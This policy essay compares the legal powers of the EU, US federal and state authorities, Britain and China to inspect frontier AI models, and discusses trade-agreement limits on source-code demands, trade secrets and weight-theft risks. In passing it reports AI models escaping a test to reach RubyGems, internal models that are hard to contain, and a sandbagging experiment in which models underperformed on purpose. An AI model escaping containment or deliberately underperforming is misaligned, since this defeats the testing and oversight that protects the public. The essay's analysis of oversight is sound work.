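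The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026) reported on December 6, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

This caution is deliberate. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as "a first tool of choice", with compulsory powers available if those fail. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, thinks information requests are not enough to enforce the Act. An incident in May supports his view. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models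 escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public collection of software, but that the company did not file the report the Act required. Without such reports, a regulator that relies on documents may not know which incidents to ask about.

The AI Office also has few people for detailed inspections. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. HCSEC had about as many to inspect one company's products. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but not enough political backing, resources or technical expertise.

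### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The investigations may depend on whether the Act applied to the summer's incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*. The incidents happened during tests. OpenAI's involved two models, one of them unreleased, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

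Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, which focuses on when a company puts something on the market. He said experts had not agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model that a company is still testing. The Commission, however, says the duties of companies with advanced models last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

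The exemption is a weak defence for a model already on the market, because nothing in the definition suggests that a company's duties stop while it tests that model. The defence is stronger for an unreleased model, but if such a model can break into another company's servers, the public faces some of the danger before any product exists. Google reported a similar incident in September, so the question concerns more than two companies.

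### The United States

U.S. federal testing of AI models depends mostly on companies' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models that companies agree to share. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give its predecessor access to major new models before and after release.

In 2025, under one such agreement, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But the companies agree to the terms of the testing and face no fine if they withdraw.

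California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to disclose information but does not let officials inspect their models. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

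The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand more. According to CBS News, it confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt.

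The FTC can question managers, which the European Commission cannot do directly under the AI Act. But the FTC's demands have to serve an investigation of possible unfair or deceptive practices, so it cannot simply examine every new model for dangerous abilities.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger legislation in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require leading AI companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. It would also let the government block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

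According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Anthropic already hosts outside evaluators, so it would find such a rule easier to follow than a small competitor. A company that helps write the rules might also arrange for inspectors to look mainly at what it does well.

Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine who would bear the costs and who would choose the evaluators, but a weaker reason to reject compulsory inspection. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, as California does by applying most of its duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, which would not obviously benefit the company. Unlike the arrangement with METR, a legal duty would continue if Anthropic changed its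 mind.

### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the most experienced government evaluators, and it designed the sandbagging experiment in which auditors struggled to identify models that underperformed on purpose. But it has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on companies' cooperation. That is unlikely to change soon. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to agree on international principles before introducing a British AI bill.

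Article 19 of China's 2023 interim measures requires companies that offer generative AI services to the public to cooperate with inspections by the responsible authorities. They must explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their rules for labelling it, and how their algorithms work. They must also provide "necessary" technical and data support. The measures do not mention model weights, but officials could interpret this duty broadly enough to include them. If a service might influence public opinion, it must also undergo a security assessment, and the company must file details of its algorithms with the government.

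Officials can punish violations under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning and order a correction, and can suspend the service if the company refuses. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential, and the measures do not require them to publish their findings.

| Jurisdiction | What authorities can compel | Who can compel it | Penalty for refusing |
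|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Documents; access to general-purpose models, including source code and weights | European Commission | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United States | Documents and testimony in a consumer protection investigation | FTC | Court order, then contempt |
| California | Safety plans, incident reports, summaries of some risk assessments | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
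| New York, from 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports | State officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| United Kingdom | No access to models under an AI-specific law | None | None |
| China | Explanations of data and algorithms; technical support | Cyberspace regulator and other authorities | Penalties under other laws, or suspension of the service |

### Models that never leave the company

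Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A law that applies only when a model is released would not cover models kept for internal use.

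China's measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The FTC could ask about an internal model if, for instance, a company had misled customers about the model's safety, but it would have trouble connecting many purely internal risks to consumers.

California's law requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those risks. The state learns what the developers concluded, but it cannot test the models to check those conclusions.

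European law is harder to interpret. The EU AI Act applies when a company places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service, which can include using the system itself. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds unpersuasive, at least for leading developers, the argument that internal use falls outside the Act because the relevant article mentions only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. Leading developers usually build an internal model into a larger system with tools and permissions, such as an AI agent that writes the company's code.

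One of the Act's explanatory passages also supports broad coverage. It exempts some models used only for internal processes, but not models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties. Companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office may learn of a model before its release.

None of this clearly overrides the exclusion for research. A company could describe an internal model as a research project even if hundreds of its engineers used it every day. The Commission can reasonably argue that such use is no longer research, but it can't be confident of winning without a court ruling or clearer legislation.

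### Trade agreements that protect source code

Some trade agreements restrict demands for source code, partly in response to compulsory reviews like those Russia imposed on Western vendors. Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) bars each member country from requiring access to source code owned by a company from another member, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software.

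The same article lets a regulator or court require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Canada could therefore demand an American AI company's code after a serious incident. A law requiring all American AI companies to submit their code before selling in Canada would be much easier to challenge.

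Article 14.17 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) contains a similar ban, but only for mass-market software, and it excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The article has no equally explicit exception for regulators, although governments can require changes to source code so that the software complies with lawful regulations. Both agreements exempt government procurement from these rules, so a ministry can still insist on inspecting software it buys for itself.

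Neither clause would stop the EU from inspecting OpenAI or Anthropic, because the EU belongs to neither agreement. Britain joined the CPTPP in December 2024, but the United States is not a member, so its clause does not protect code owned by an American company. Neither clause mentions weights. Programmers do not write weights as text, so a regulator might be able to demand them even where it could not demand source code, though a company could argue that weights express an algorithm.

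The USMCA was due for a joint review in July 2026. If a member refused to extend it, the agreement would remain in force until 2036, with a review every year, unless a member withdrew with six months' notice. The CPTPP has no comparable expiry date.

### Trade secrets

AI companies object that inspectors could expose information their competitors would pay a great deal for. According to Mondaq, an AI company's advantage often comes from how it trains its systems rather than from its source code. Training methods are hard to patent, so companies rely on secrecy, which is difficult to restore after a leak.

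EU law allows inspectors to see trade secrets but restricts what they may do with them. The EU AI Act requires officials and others who apply it to protect confidential business information, including source code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). They may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it (myctrl.tools, *Article 78.2*).

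Germany's Federal Supreme Court balanced similar interests in a 2024 competition case, when it ruled that any disclosure of trade secrets must be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate" (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Under that approach, an AI company could contest an overly broad request but could not refuse every request by calling the information secret.

The Commission also has some control over what stays confidential. In formal proceedings, it can make a company justify each claim of secrecy and supply a version of the document that others may read. If it finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it can release the information after letting the company object. Anthropic, by contrast, could decide which evidence to remove from METR's October report on automated research.

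### Could inspection help someone steal the weights?

Theft of the weights would be much worse than a leaked document. At two bytes each, the 70 billion weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The most advanced models are probably larger, but one would still fit on a few drives. With the weights and enough computing power, the thief could run the model without the company's safeguards and retrain it to obey dangerous requests. The company could not repair the damage the way a vendor can fix a flaw in stolen source code, because the thief would still have the weights.

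Each additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target, and a government agency that held models from several companies would be a particularly attractive one. Inspectors might also be bribed or hacked, or might work for a foreign state. These are good reasons to keep the weights on the company's own servers.

Controlled access would protect a model's weights better than it protected Western source code in Russia's reviews. An expert who inspects source code in a secure room can remember a vulnerability after leaving, but nobody can memorise 70 billion weights. The company could block downloads and limit how much data leaves the room while still letting inspectors retrain the model and measure its activations. Trade secrets would be harder to protect than the weights, because inspectors could remember a training method.

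A company can use its logs to see evaluators' test questions, but also to detect someone copying the model's weights. Under the EU's rule, the Commission may have logging switched off only as far as the evaluation requires. It could, for instance, hide the evaluators' prompts and results while letting the company monitor how much data leaves its servers.
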